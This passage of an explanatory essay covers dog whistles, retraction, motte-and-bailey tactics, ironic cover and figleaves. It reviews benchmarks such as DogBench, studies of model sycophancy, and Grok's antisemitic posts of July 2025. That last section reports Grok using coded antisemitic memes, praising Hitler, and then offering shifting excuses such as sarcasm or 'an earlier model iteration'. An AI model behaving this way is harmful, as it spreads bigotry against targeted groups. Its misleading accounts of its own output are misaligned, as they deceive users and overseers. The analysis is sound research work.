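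With coded terms, 21.25% of answers were harmful when the prompt called for support, 15.29% when it was neutral and 13.50% when it called for opposition. With explicit terms, the rate stayed between 3.41% and 4.12% regardless of the prompt's stance.

Larger models had slightly higher harm rates on coded prompts. The rate was 16.78% for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights and 19.75% with 70 billion. For Qwen2.5, it was 15.09% with 32 billion weights and 15.99% with 72 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may understand the hidden meaning better and so produce more harmful text. One template asked the models to explain a term's implicit meaning, but Claude scored the answers for harm and not for accuracy, so the results can't confirm this.

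### How far to trust the fourfold gap

Claude judged answers to coded and explicit prompts by different rules. For coded prompts, it received the term's hidden meaning and could mark an answer as a refusal, harmless, implicitly harmful or explicitly harmful, with the last two counting as failures. For explicit prompts, it received no hidden meaning and had no category for implicit harm. The instructions for explicit prompts reduced this difference by counting answers that justified or normalised harmful attitudes as harmful. But only answers to coded prompts could fail because of a meaning that wasn't visible in the text.

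Liu and colleagues break down the failures of only one model, the smaller Llama, and nearly all of its failures on coded prompts were implicitly harmful answers. Claude marked 16.45% of the model's answers to coded prompts as implicitly harmful and 0.33% as explicitly harmful. Its failure rate on explicit prompts was 5.80%. If only explicitly harmful answers had counted as failures, the coded prompts would probably have looked safer than the explicit ones.

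In some of the implicit failures, the model may also have used the coded term in its ordinary sense. The terms include "Google", "public school", "property rights" and "religious freedom". White supremacists on the forum 4chan used "Google" in place of a slur, but a model asked for an editorial opposing Google will most likely write about the company's power over advertising. Claude had been told the hidden meaning, so it might read the editorial as an attack on a group of people. Editorials are seldom neutral, but Claude wouldn't always misread them this way, because its instructions allowed it to mark neutral or critical uses as harmless.

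Liu and colleagues compared 500 of Claude's judgements with human ones and found 92.6% agreement. This suggests that Claude applied the rules well, but it doesn't show that the rules separate coded uses from ordinary ones. A better check would be to replace "Google" with "Microsoft" and tell the judge that "Microsoft" has the same hidden meaning. If the judge then found harm in editorials about Microsoft, its instructions would be causing that finding.

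The comparison by stance has a related problem, because it averages friendly and hostile requests under the same label. If the terms have their coded meanings, supporting "White Lives Matter" and opposing "Google" are both hostile, since the first term names a cause and the second names the people being targeted.

The explicit prompts aren't an exact match for the coded ones either. The templates are identical, but an editorial in favour of property rights is an ordinary request, while a model could refuse to write one in favour of an insult because the request makes little sense.

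The results may also rest on far fewer terms than DogBench contains. Five templates ask for a supportive opinion, so 118 explicit terms would give 590 prompts per model. But all ten models' harm rates on these prompts are multiples of 1/175, as they would be with 35 terms. The rates for coded opinion prompts similarly suggest about 36 terms instead of 223. If each model answered about 1,800 coded prompts, the difference between the two Qwen2.5 models is about 16 answers, which could easily be chance. A check that used different sampling settings also probably contains a copying error, because its figures for the smaller Llama on explicit prompts are identical to the larger Llama's in the main results.

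Coded terms could still plausibly get more harmful text past a model's training than slurs do, since a coded term read literally gives no grounds for refusal, but DogBench doesn't reliably estimate how much more. The ten models tested are also old. The newest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, came out in August 2025, and Mixtral-8x7B, which had the highest harm rate on coded prompts at 24.59%, dates from December 2023.

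DogBench also does not show that models use coded words unprompted, because every prompt supplied the term. Some prompts asked for a story in which characters use it as a code word. Evidence about unprompted use has to come from other sources, such as the posts that the chatbot Grok published in July 2025.

### Choosing words that only insiders will understand

Producing a dog whistle properly means choosing an expression that insiders will understand and outsiders won't, but DogBench supplied the expression. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to testing that choice. It tests models on Chouxiang, a style of Chinese internet slang that began around 2015 as a way to vent and avoid censorship and has since become a playful code among young people. Writers replace characters with emojis,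 similar-sounding words or pieces of other characters.

Models had to translate expressions into standard Chinese, pick the right meaning from a list, and pick the expression that best fitted a conversation. The table shows the results for three of the larger models. An LLM judge scored translation out of 100%, giving half marks for partly correct answers.

| Model | Translating | Picking the meaning | Picking a fitting expression |
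|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 82% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.4% | 75% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 44.8% | 94% | 78% |

Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's ability, because a model that can pick out the right meaning from a list may still be unable to supply it. All five of the largest models that Lin and colleagues tested were also better at picking the meaning than at picking a fitting expression. This is consistent with recognising a code being easier than using it, though the second task may just have had more than one reasonable answer. Even in the second task, the models only chose from expressions that somebody else had written.

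*SNEAK* (2026) uses a party game in which the player has to come up with the hint. The player sees a category, such as kitchen appliances, a list of words, and the secret word, such as "fridge". The player then writes a message of one to five words that should convince someone who knows the secret that the player knows it too, without letting anyone else guess it confidently. "Keeps milk cold" would give the secret away, while "Like my grandmother's green one" would mean nothing to anyone outside the family. A good hint falls between the two. Dan has to strike the same balance between sensitivity and specificity with "tourists".

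The game has an advantage over any glossary because its hints are new, so a model can't succeed by remembering what journalists have written about them. An evaluator can also score it fairly by showing the same hints to a reader who knows the secret and to one who doesn't, and counting how often each gets them right.

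## Taking a claim back and making it again

Dan took back his remark about the tourists when the newcomer challenged him, then made it again the next morning. What a retraction does helps explain what is wrong with this.

Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, defines a retraction as a speech act that ends the rights and duties that an earlier one created. For example, someone who asserts something owes reasons for it if asked, until she retracts it. In 2000 Al Gore conceded the US presidential election to George W. Bush, and his concession had force until he took it back as the margin in Florida narrowed.

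Clarifying and apologising can look like taking a claim back. A speaker who clarifies keeps the claim and adjusts it, like the witness at O. J. Simpson's trial who said a woman "clung" to them and then changed this to "collapsed on me". A speaker who apologises may be sorry for a remark and still stand by it. Kukla, in *The Ethics of Retraction*, adds that people apologise to someone in particular but retract for everybody. Dan could apologise to the newcomer alone, but he can't retract the claim for the newcomer and keep it for the regulars.

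Denying that one said something also differs from retracting it. After the *Irish Times* quoted Donald Trump comparing wind farms to the Lockerbie bombing, he tweeted that he never said it. Caponetto points out that people can retract only their own speech acts, so someone who retracts a claim admits responsibility for it, while someone who denies making it tries to avoid that responsibility. Dan therefore gives up some deniability by retracting, but he no longer has to defend the claim.

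### What a retraction leaves behind

A retraction ends the speaker's commitment, but Caponetto notes that it doesn't automatically reverse the claim's effects on the audience. Someone who became angry at the stallholders because of Dan's post may stay angry after he retracts it.

Psychologists have measured how far beliefs survive a correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the usual experiment, in which people read about an event such as a warehouse fire. One group reads that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and later reads that they didn't. A second group reads only the false cause, and a third never reads about the liquids. The correction usually reduces people's reliance on the false cause, but often not to the level of those who never read about it. This can happen even when people remember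 the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*.

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Misinformation still influenced people after it was corrected, but the effect was small on average (a correlation of −0.05) and only just statistically significant. Corrections worked less well after a delay or when people had already encountered the claim several times. They worked better when they came from the source of the false claim.

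That last result matters because Caponetto wouldn't count many of the "retractions" in these experiments as retractions. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, had 435 people read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish. One reporter blamed a company for dumping chemicals, and a different reporter said there was no evidence of this. Afterwards, readers agreed less with the accusation on all nine questions measuring their understanding of the event. The reporters' credibility affected readers' later judgements only if readers learned about it before reading the statements. So a reader who finds out on Friday that Dan is unreliable may not revise what she concluded on Monday.

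The evidence is weaker for claims about a person's character. *Did he or didn't he* reports that some studies find a lasting influence on impressions of people and others don't. Dan's complaint gives the cause of an event, the ruin of the market square, so it is closer to the cases where the influence is well established. His own retraction should still remove more of that influence than the newcomer's objection would, which gives him a reason to make the claim again.

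### The motte and the bailey

A speaker can also retreat from a claim without retracting it. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005) compares some philosophical positions to a type of medieval castle. People want to live in the bailey, a pleasant piece of land protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. When attackers press hard, they retreat to the motte, a dank stone tower on a mound, and they return to the bailey once the attackers give up. The bailey stands for a bold claim the speaker wants to make, and the motte for a modest one that is easy to defend.

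"Morality is socially constructed", for example, sounds like a radical claim about right and wrong. When challenged, the speaker says it means only that people's beliefs about right and wrong are socially constructed, which hardly anyone would dispute. When the critic leaves, the speaker makes the radical claim again. Blog posts such as Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped to make this tactic widely known.

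Unlike someone who retracts a bold claim, someone who retreats to the motte doesn't admit to having made it, and presents the modest claim as the real one all along. A speaker can do both. Suppose Dan drops the code and complains openly about the new stalls in the market.

| When | What Dan writes | What he is committed to afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | "The new stalls have driven the local traders out." | The new stalls drove the local traders out |
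| Monday noon, after the newcomer posts a list showing that every local trader is still there | "OK, I take that back. All I'm saying is that the market has changed." | The market has changed |
| Tuesday, with the newcomer away | "Now that the new stalls have driven the local traders out, who'll pay for the Christmas lights?" | Both claims |
| Wednesday, after the newcomer objects | "Like I told you, all I'm saying is that the market has changed." | Both claims |

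On Tuesday, Dan takes the bold claim for granted instead of asserting it. Caponetto counts this as inconsistent behaviour in someone who has retracted the claim. Wednesday's reply only repeats the modest claim, although it sounds like a second retraction. Monday's retraction doesn't cover Tuesday's post either, because a speaker can retract only what they have already said. The newcomer can still ask Dan for his evidence.

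Philosophers disagree about whether Monday's retraction still counts after Tuesday's post. Caponetto discusses a case, from Kukla and a co-author, of a technology boss who says that women don't make good programmers, takes it back under pressure, and goes on hiring only men. Kukla holds that a retraction fails if the speaker keeps acting as though entitled to the claim. Caponetto thinks the boss's retraction is flawed but still counts, so he can tell a reporter who later asks for evidence that he withdrew the claim. Dan owes reasons on either view because he has made his claim again. The disagreement would matter if, instead of posting again, he had organised a boycott of the new stalls.

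In *Nevermind*, Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024) treat a retraction as a proposal that the audience can reject. This fits how people treat repeat offenders. A newcomer who has watched Dan do this three times may well refuse to accept the fourth retraction. Kukla warns that if retraction is too easy, nobody can rely on what a conversation has settled, and if it is too hard, people can't correct their mistakes.

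Making a withdrawn claim again isn't always a trick. If the newcomer's list turned out to be five years old, Dan could say so and take back his retraction. Caponetto allows for that. Tuesday's post is objectionable because Dan carries on as if Monday's exchange had never happened.

Shackel later explained on the blog Practical Ethics that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims, not a fallacy in a single argument. Members of a group can therefore split the claims between them, so that one makes the bold claim while another defends the modest one, and neither contradicts himself. Shackel thinks people who say they adhere to the whole doctrine are still open to criticism.

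### When models withdraw their answers

No study appears to test directly whether a language model withdraws a claim when challenged and then makes it again, though existing studies cover parts of this pattern.

Small models seldom retract a wrong answer on their own. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes*, Yang and Jia (2025) began a model's reply with a wrong answer it had given earlier, such as "Hillary Clinton" for a politician born in New York City, and let it continue. They used only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about the facts separately. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the set of questions.

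Yang and Jia then trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model was treating an answer as correct. The classifier predicted retractions better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Shifting the activity towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and shifting it the other way stopped nearly all retractions. A model's "belief" as it writes can thus conflict with its answer when asked separately, and this conflict alone might explain why a model repeats a claim it has retracted. The study left out reasoning models, which often correct themselves midway through an answer.

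Models change their answers more readily when someone pushes them. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) examined questions on which a model was easy to sway. With no note, 5.2% of its correct answers became wrong, compared with 27.6% after a note that only stated a wrong answer and 40.2% after a note with a false argument. Letting the model see its own earlier answer reduced the figures for the two notes to 1.9% and 20.5%, but also made it less likely to accept a correct note.

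A model may also withdraw more than it should. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction*, asked ten models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. All ten answered correctly at first. After the researchers withdrew the priority, 93.1% of the new answers were right when the choice should have changed, but only 46.7% were right when it should have stayed the same because the original candidate also had the highest score.

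Letting the models reason briefly first raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across four sets of problems. The models evidently tended to drop a conclusion when they dropped one of the reasons for it. A model that later returned to its first candidate would be right to restate the claim it had withdrawn.

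The closest evidence on relapse within a task concerns actions. *SecondChance* (2026) tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, recover from errors. Later steps undid 4 of 58 corrections in one test environment and 1 of 26 in another. In a separate test, the experimenters made the correction themselves and let the agent continue. The agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs, and in 17 of those 20 it was still undone at the end. The agents in these tests had no critic to placate.

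In conversational tests, the critic stays throughout. *FIGS* (2026) describes SYCON-Bench, a benchmark in which a user pushes back for five rounds, and the score is how often the model changes sides. *SPINE* (2026) uses up to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's last reply. A model that changed sides twice in such a test would have returned to its claim while the critic was still there, whereas Dan waits until the critic has gone.

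Models can probably produce the tactic on request, though that too seems untested. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models for three other evasive moves: changing the subject, attacking the opponent, and answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults. When the request came from a supposed debate coach, the models hardly ever refused, but they typically named the move in the same reply, which would spoil it in a real argument.

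To use the tactic deliberately, a model would need to keep track of what it is committed to. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The models mostly recognised that this is an odd thing to assert, and they accepted it much more often when the speaker was only reading the first part aloud. But their reasoning suggested they were applying a learned rule about such sentences rather than working out what the speaker must believe. It is therefore unclear whether they would apply the same standard to a claim they had withdrawn ten messages earlier.

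### Innocent ways to get the same pattern

Suppose a chatbot says the new stalls drove out the local traders, withdraws the claim when a user objects, and repeats it later. It may just be agreeing with whoever spoke last. If the newcomer objects and a regular then insists that the traders have gone, a compliant model will side with each in turn. An evaluator could check this by having the regular blame parking charges instead. A compliant model would accept that explanation, while one using Dan's tactic would go back to blaming the stalls. Dan also returns to his claim when no regular encourages him.

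Chance can also produce this pattern. If a model makes the claim in 60% of its answers whatever came before, it will make the claim, omit it and make it again in three consecutive answers 14.4% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6). Repeating the conversation with a neutral message in place of the objection would show how much of the pattern is due to chance. If the claim disappears and returns just as often, the objection did not cause the pattern.

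*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar control. The researchers asked eleven models each of about 240 moral questions 21 times to estimate how close each model was to wavering, before comparing answers with and without pressure. The study also shows why a model's explanation for a change is poor evidence. In one arithmetic problem, a model under pressure wrote that it had recalculated but showed no calculation, and it switched sides, giving a new wrong figure.

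When a model takes back a claim in one conversation and makes it again in another, the most likely explanation is that it has no memory of the retraction. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of how chatbots reproduce the language of perpetrators, took four models that rarely refused requests and challenged them about their harmful answers. They acknowledged the harm in all 6,377 cases. The study gives a rate of at least 99% for the original behaviour when the same prompts are used in new conversations, later that day and a week later. But it labels some of these later rates "implied" because it assumes that a correction in one conversation can't affect another.

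*Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar with factual errors. In a fresh chat, the researchers re-asked 81 questions on which a small model had kept its wrong answer after a follow-up message. None of the new answers was right. Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording, but a model without memory would lose that correction in the next chat too.

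A chatbot's retraction to one user hardly counts as a retraction by Kukla's standard, because the chatbot keeps making the claim to everyone else. That could seriously mislead a user who takes "You're right, I was wrong" as a lasting correction, but it isn't Dan's tactic. An evaluator can tell the two apart by copying the retraction into the new conversation. If the model then drops the claim or openly reconsiders it, it had repeated the claim because it had no record of the retraction.

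A model that repeats the claim while its retraction is still visible in the conversation may just have lost track. The best remaining check is again to vary the audience. A model that has lost track should repeat the claim about as often whether or not it has been told that the objector has left. The model is behaving like Dan if it repeats the claim mainly after being told that the objector has left, and if the same departure makes no difference when nobody has objected.

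## Irony and joking as cover

When the newcomer pressed Dan about his first post, he said it was a joke. Grice's account of irony doesn't help him much, because nothing in the post showed that he disbelieved it. His claim to be joking is easier to defend under two later theories, which don't treat irony as simply meaning the opposite of what one says.

### Echoing and pretending

In *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023) explain both theories with one example. Diana recommends a new vegetarian restaurant to Nausicaa and Richard. After a very disappointing main course, Nausicaa tells Richard, "The food is really succulent!" If Richard already knows that she dislikes the food, she isn't informing him of anything. Asking him whether he had remembered to get the restaurant's business card would be just as ironic, though a question has no obvious opposite for her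 to mean.

According to Sperber and Wilson's echo theory, Nausicaa repeats a thought she attributes to Diana to show how ridiculous she finds it. The thought can also be one she used to hold herself, such as her hope of a memorable lunch. According to the pretence theory of the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, she plays the part of someone who would say such a thing sincerely, and mocks that person and anyone who would agree. *Écho et feintise* (Currie, 2008) describes a version in which the ironist pretends to adopt a defective perspective. On both theories, the speaker conveys a mocking or disapproving attitude without stating it.

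Suppose Dan writes, "Hide your parking permits, the tourists are coming!" On the echo theory, he is repeating the alarm of the more excitable regulars. But Wilson, quoted by Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, observes that a speaker's attitude to an echoed thought can range from amused tolerance to outrage, and that there may be no sharp line between clearly ironic attitudes and others. Dan may think the regulars are overreacting and still think they have a point. On the pretence theory, he is playing a ranting local, but he may largely agree with that local and be mocking only the ranting. Because he never states his attitude, nobody can quote him to show how much of the complaint he rejected.

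Each theory also limits the excuse. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, explains that on the pretence theory the speaker expects the audience to see through the act, so Dan must have given them a way to recognise it. On the echo theory, he needs somebody to echo. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, note that irony blames by apparent praise much more often than it praises by apparent blame, because praising by apparent blame works only if somebody in particular held the negative view. If John reaches the semi-final of a tournament, Mary can say ironically that he was certainly knocked out early, but the irony fails unless someone had expected or wanted him to lose. Dan's post is apparent blame, so he has to be able to point to a person who really complains like that. He can do this easily on his forum, because hostile forums have more such people.

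A regular who jokes constantly also builds a reputation that makes it easier to claim later that a remark was a joke. In experiments that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review, people found the same remark more sarcastic when it came from someone in an occupation they associated with irony, such as a comedian, than when it came from an English professor.

### Poe's law

Forum readers can't hear a writer's tone of voice or see their face. In 2005, during an online argument about creationism, a forum member named Nathan Poe wrote that unless a parody of a creationist included a winking smiley or some other blatant sign of humour, someone would mistake it for the real thing. People now call this Poe's law and apply it to parodies of any extreme view.

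Poe's law is an adage, not a measured result, but it describes a familiar problem. Readers can also make the opposite mistake, and someone who has seen many parodies may take a sincere extremist for another parodist. Poe's remedy of adding a winking smiley doesn't help with Dan, because he can add one to something he means.

### How a figleaf works

A speaker who expresses an offensive meaning openly, rather than hiding it in a dog whistle, needs a different kind of cover. Saul (2017) calls this a figleaf in *Racial Figleaves, the Shifting Boundaries of the Permissible*. A racial figleaf is a remark that accompanies an otherwise openly racist statement and casts doubt on whether the speaker is racist. The best-known example is "I'm not a racist, but", which in Saul's view often fails because people recognise it so easily.

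The conservative commentator Glenn Beck used a more elaborate form of cover when he interviewed Keith Ellison, a Muslim congressman. Beck said he liked Muslims but felt like saying, "Sir, prove to me that you are not working with our enemies." He added that he knew Ellison wasn't. His defenders could insist that he had only mentioned the demand, not made it. In *Figleaves* (Oxford University Press), Saul gives "I'm only asking" as another example. It lets people spread a conspiracy theory without offering evidence, since they can ask about something without knowing that it is true.

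"I'm only joking" is closest to the type of figleaf that Saul (2019), in *What is Happening to Our Norms Against Racist Speech?*, calls "context as figleaf". An actor who speaks a racist line in a play doesn't reveal his own views, and other speakers can claim that their remarks were also made in a special setting. Trump did this when he dismissed a recording of his comments about women as "locker room talk". Turri (2022), in *Figleaves Right and Left*, uses "force figleaf" for recasting a bigoted remark as a different kind of act, such as imitation.

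Saul argues that figleaves gradually change what audiences accept. On this account, most white Americans follow a rule like "don't be racist", and many believe a remark is racist only if the speaker is consciously racist. An openly racist remark makes these listeners feel they should object. A figleaf removes that obligation even if it only confuses them, because they can stay silent while they are in doubt. When nobody objects, the remark becomes something a non-racist might say. After enough repetition, speakers can drop the figleaf, and slightly milder proposals begin to look reasonable. Saul observes that after Trump proposed banning Muslims from entering the United States "until our country's representatives can figure out what is going on", a ban on all Syrians came to seem the moderate position in the Republican primary.

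There is better evidence that figleaves give supporters a defence to cite than that they make remarks less shocking over time. Saul quotes supporters who defended Trump's description of Mexican immigrants as rapists by citing what he said next, that some were presumably good people. But these supporters might have found another defence without the figleaf, and news programmes repeated the proposed ban so often that it might have lost its shock anyway.

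### Disclaimers that people mean

Some people use these phrases sincerely. Saul accepts that people in some groups, especially older people, may say "I'm not a racist, but" before any remark remotely related to black people, simply out of caution. Listeners outside those groups may then suspect racism that they wouldn't have suspected from the remark alone.

A claim of satire can also be sincere. In 2018, soon after the *New York Times* hired the journalist Sarah Jeong, critics found old posts in which she insulted white people. Jeong said she had meant them as satire, mimicking the language of people who harassed her online. Turri points out that Saul's examples all come from conservatives, classifies Jeong's explanation as a figleaf, and objects that neither she nor the newspaper gave evidence for it. But if her explanation was true, it was also just an accurate description of the posts.

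To handle such cases, Saul defines a figleaf by its effect on an audience, whatever the speaker intended. Critics therefore don't have to guess what a speaker was thinking, but they also can't use the label as proof of bad faith. If Dan says he was joking and some of his readers stop worrying, his remark has worked as a figleaf whether or not he really was joking.

### Joking as a deliberate method

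A style guide leaked in 2017 from the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website founded by Andrew Anglin, told writers to use racial slurs in a half-joking way. It said that readers new to the ideology "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not" (quoted in Sinokki 2025, *Welcome to the Dark Side*). Anglin wanted to create the confusion that Poe had described as a hazard for people who write parody. He called the joking "obviously a ploy" and wrote that he really did want to kill Jews.

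According to HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook*, the Daily Stormer's guide also recommended that writers quote mainstream news articles at length to make their own posts seem more respectable.

Besides providing deniability, the humour was meant to make the ideas easier to accept. The guide compared it to the cherry flavour in children's medicine, and the site was meant for people who were just becoming aware of such ideas. Sinokki argues that to see why an extremist joke is funny, a reader has to look briefly at its target through the ideology. Sinokki considers this the crucial first step towards accepting the ideology, though not the same as accepting it. The argument draws on theories of humour and ideology, not on a study of readers who converted. The guide is strong evidence of what Anglin was trying to do, but much weaker evidence that it worked. It also doesn't show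 that other forums with the same tone have a plan, and Dan's regulars may have picked up the habit from each other.

### Whether jokes change what listeners tolerate

Psychologists have tested the narrower claim that disparaging jokes make listeners more tolerant of discrimination. McLatchie and Thomae (2023) summarise the theory behind it in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*. In this theory, such a joke puts people in an uncritical frame of mind and suggests that others present tolerate prejudice, so people who are already prejudiced feel freer to express it.

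In one experiment they cite, Thomas Ford and colleagues had 101 Americans imagine working in a clothes shop where their colleagues exchanged anti-Muslim jokes, harmless jokes, or serious remarks with the same anti-Muslim content. Participants then read about a manager who kept a new Muslim employee away from customers because of her burqa, and rated how bad they would feel if they had done the same. Among those who had read the anti-Muslim jokes, more prejudiced participants expected to feel much less bad. In the other two groups, prejudice made no significant difference. Other people had rated the serious remarks as equally disparaging, so the joking form apparently mattered.

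*The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* reports that participants in Chile judged prejudice against gay men more acceptable after reading jokes about them. A second experiment found no such effect for jokes about terrorists, presumably because people already considered it acceptable to despise them.

A related finding has since failed to replicate. In 2013 Thomae and a co-author reported that sexist jokes made men who were hostile to women rate themselves as more likely to commit rape in imagined situations. McLatchie and Thomae repeated the experiment twice, with 530 men in all and a preregistered analysis plan, and found no such increase. With the original data included, the results were about 25 times as likely if the jokes had no effect as if they had the predicted effect.

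This failure makes a small experiment with a similar design less convincing, but it doesn't refute Ford's result, because saying that one would commit rape is very different from tolerating a manager's discrimination. These experiments also measured reactions minutes after a few jokes, while Saul's theory is about changes that build up over months or years.

### What models make of jokes

Language models tested by mid-2025 were still uneven at recognising irony. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, concludes that making models larger doesn't guarantee that they understand sarcasm, particularly when it depends on culture or context. It cites a benchmark on which models transferred poorly from varieties of English such as British to others such as Indian, and did especially badly on sarcasm. Newer models may well do better, but a remark like Dan's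 would still be hard for any reader to interpret because it may be neither clearly sarcastic nor clearly sincere.

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) told five models from 2024 and 2025 which groups the speaker and listener of a joke belonged to, and asked them to judge the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain. The models hardly ever chose "uncertain". They judged jokes about Chinese people malicious 73.1% of the time when a white speaker told them to a black listener, and 44.3% of the time when a black speaker told the same jokes to a white listener.

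Kim and colleagues think models should take the speaker into account, since a joke can mean different things from different people, but they object that the models reached confident verdicts on very little evidence. A model that judges intent this way would rely heavily on which group Dan belonged to, so it would be bad at telling whether he was joking.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues used 80 templates to ask models to write jokes told by a member of one group about another, then swapped the groups. Some requests were friendly and others openly malicious. Models generally refused more often when the speaker came from the more privileged group. The table shows the difference in refusal rates, in percentage points.

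| Joke refused more often | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about poor people | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied person about physically disabled people | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White person about black people | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Man about women | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

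A model that refuses both versions of a request can also show a small difference, so a small difference doesn't mean that the model is permissive. Models also refused in different ways. GPT-4o flatly refused 62.7% of requests for a white person's joke about black people. When the races were reversed, it flatly refused 25.0% of requests and offered a substitute joke in 47.5% of its responses.

### Requested jokes, chosen irony and later excuses

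When a user asks for a joke, the request makes it obvious that the joke is not a sincere statement. This is less obvious to other readers if the user posts the joke without the request. Kim and colleagues studied only requested jokes, as did DogBench. In DogBench, humour prompts drew more harmful answers on average than other prompts. A model can also add its own figleaf by saying that the joke is all in good fun. Kim and colleagues ignored such disclaimers when they decided whether a model had refused, so their refusal rates don't show how often models added them.

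When a model uses irony unprompted, there is no request for a joke to signal that it isn't serious. If a user asks where to park and a chatbot replies, "Hide your permits, the tourists are coming!", the user has to work out whether it is mocking someone, and whom. Refusal rates for requested jokes are weak evidence of how often a model would use irony unprompted.

A model may also say it was being ironic only after someone criticises it, as Grok did in July 2025. This is weak evidence that the remark was ironic, because a model that tends to placate critics could say the same about almost anything it wrote. An evaluator could test for this by criticising an answer that nobody would write as a joke, such as a wrong figure for the parking charge. If the model says it was joking about that too, its claims of irony deserve little trust.

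## Grok's posts of July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. People on X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public. About 80% of these requests come from inside existing threads, according to *Asking Grok* (2026). On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks that ranged from coded hints to open praise of Hitler, then offered several incompatible excuses.

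### A surname and a meme

Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly." The next day, a user asked Grok whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Grok answered that Jewish executives dominate the major studios. It added that "critics substantiate" the effect of this on the films' content, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*. These are weasel words because Grok didn't name the critics, but the user's question had already suggested the answer.

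On July 8, someone asked who the woman in a picture was. Grok replied that she was Cindy Steinberg and was celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas. It added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Grok had misidentified the woman. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, traces the name to a troll account, and the picture seems to come from a video that was on TikTok by 2021.

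Gizmodo explains that people post "every damn time" in response to a Jewish surname to say that Jews are always responsible for something nefarious. Readers who don't know the meme see only a vague complaint, which makes the phrase a dog whistle of the kind Saul calls an overt code. Grok used other dog whistles too. OHPI's *When AI goes full Nazi* reports that it blamed "rootless cosmopolitans", a phrase Soviet newspapers used in the 1940s.

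When users asked Grok what it had meant by the remark about the surname, it called the remark "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme" about people with such names in far-left activism, and added, "Not every time, but enough to raise eyebrows," according to CBS News. Calling the remark cheeky is a mild form of ironic distancing. "Not every time" resembles a retreat to the motte, although the weaker claim is also antisemitic and hardly easier to defend. OHPI says bigoted groups commonly use "noticing" to deny responsibility, by claiming that they are only pointing out a fact.

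Other replies from Grok also contained hedges. Marcus, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI echoes antisemitic tropes after latest 'politically incorrect' update*, quotes one about the meme: "some say it's real observation, others call it hate." When a user asked whether the update had made Grok more antisemitic, the reply was a figleaf that denied this and described Grok as "still allergic to hoaxes and bigotry".

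But a speaker who wants to keep a code deniable doesn't explain it to whoever asks. Dan never explains "tourists" to the newcomer, whereas Grok told users that its phrase referred to Jewish surnames. This shows that Grok could recognise the code, and it had apparently used the code unprompted. It got no advantage from the ambiguity, though, because it explained the phrase as soon as someone asked.

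Andrew Torba, the founder of a social network popular with extremists, noticed the posts and wrote, "Incredible things are happening." Grok's replies were explicit rather than deniable. When a user asked under Torba's post which twentieth-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem," Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." In another post it wrote, "Yeah, I said it."

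The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, mentions one exchange that might suggest a strategy, in which Grok told a Jewish user who asked that it was against "genocidal" solutions. A strategic speaker might tell Torba's followers and a Jewish user different things, but a chatbot that agrees with whoever is asking would do the same. A strategic speaker would also have known that both audiences could read both replies.

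### The excuses

xAI's staff began deleting the posts that day. By then Grok had also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a video game. The table shows how it accounted for its posts on July 8 and 9, as quoted by CBS News, IBTimes UK's *'Mechahitler Grok' Goes on Pro-Nazi Tirade* (2025), Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) and CNBC's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot denies that it praised Hitler* (2025).

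| What Grok wrote | Quoted by | What it concedes | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising Hitler was "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" | CBS News | The post existed and was wrong | Retraction, with the blame put on another version |
| The post was "a botched attempt at sarcasm" | IBTimes UK | Grok wrote it but didn't mean it | Ironic distancing |
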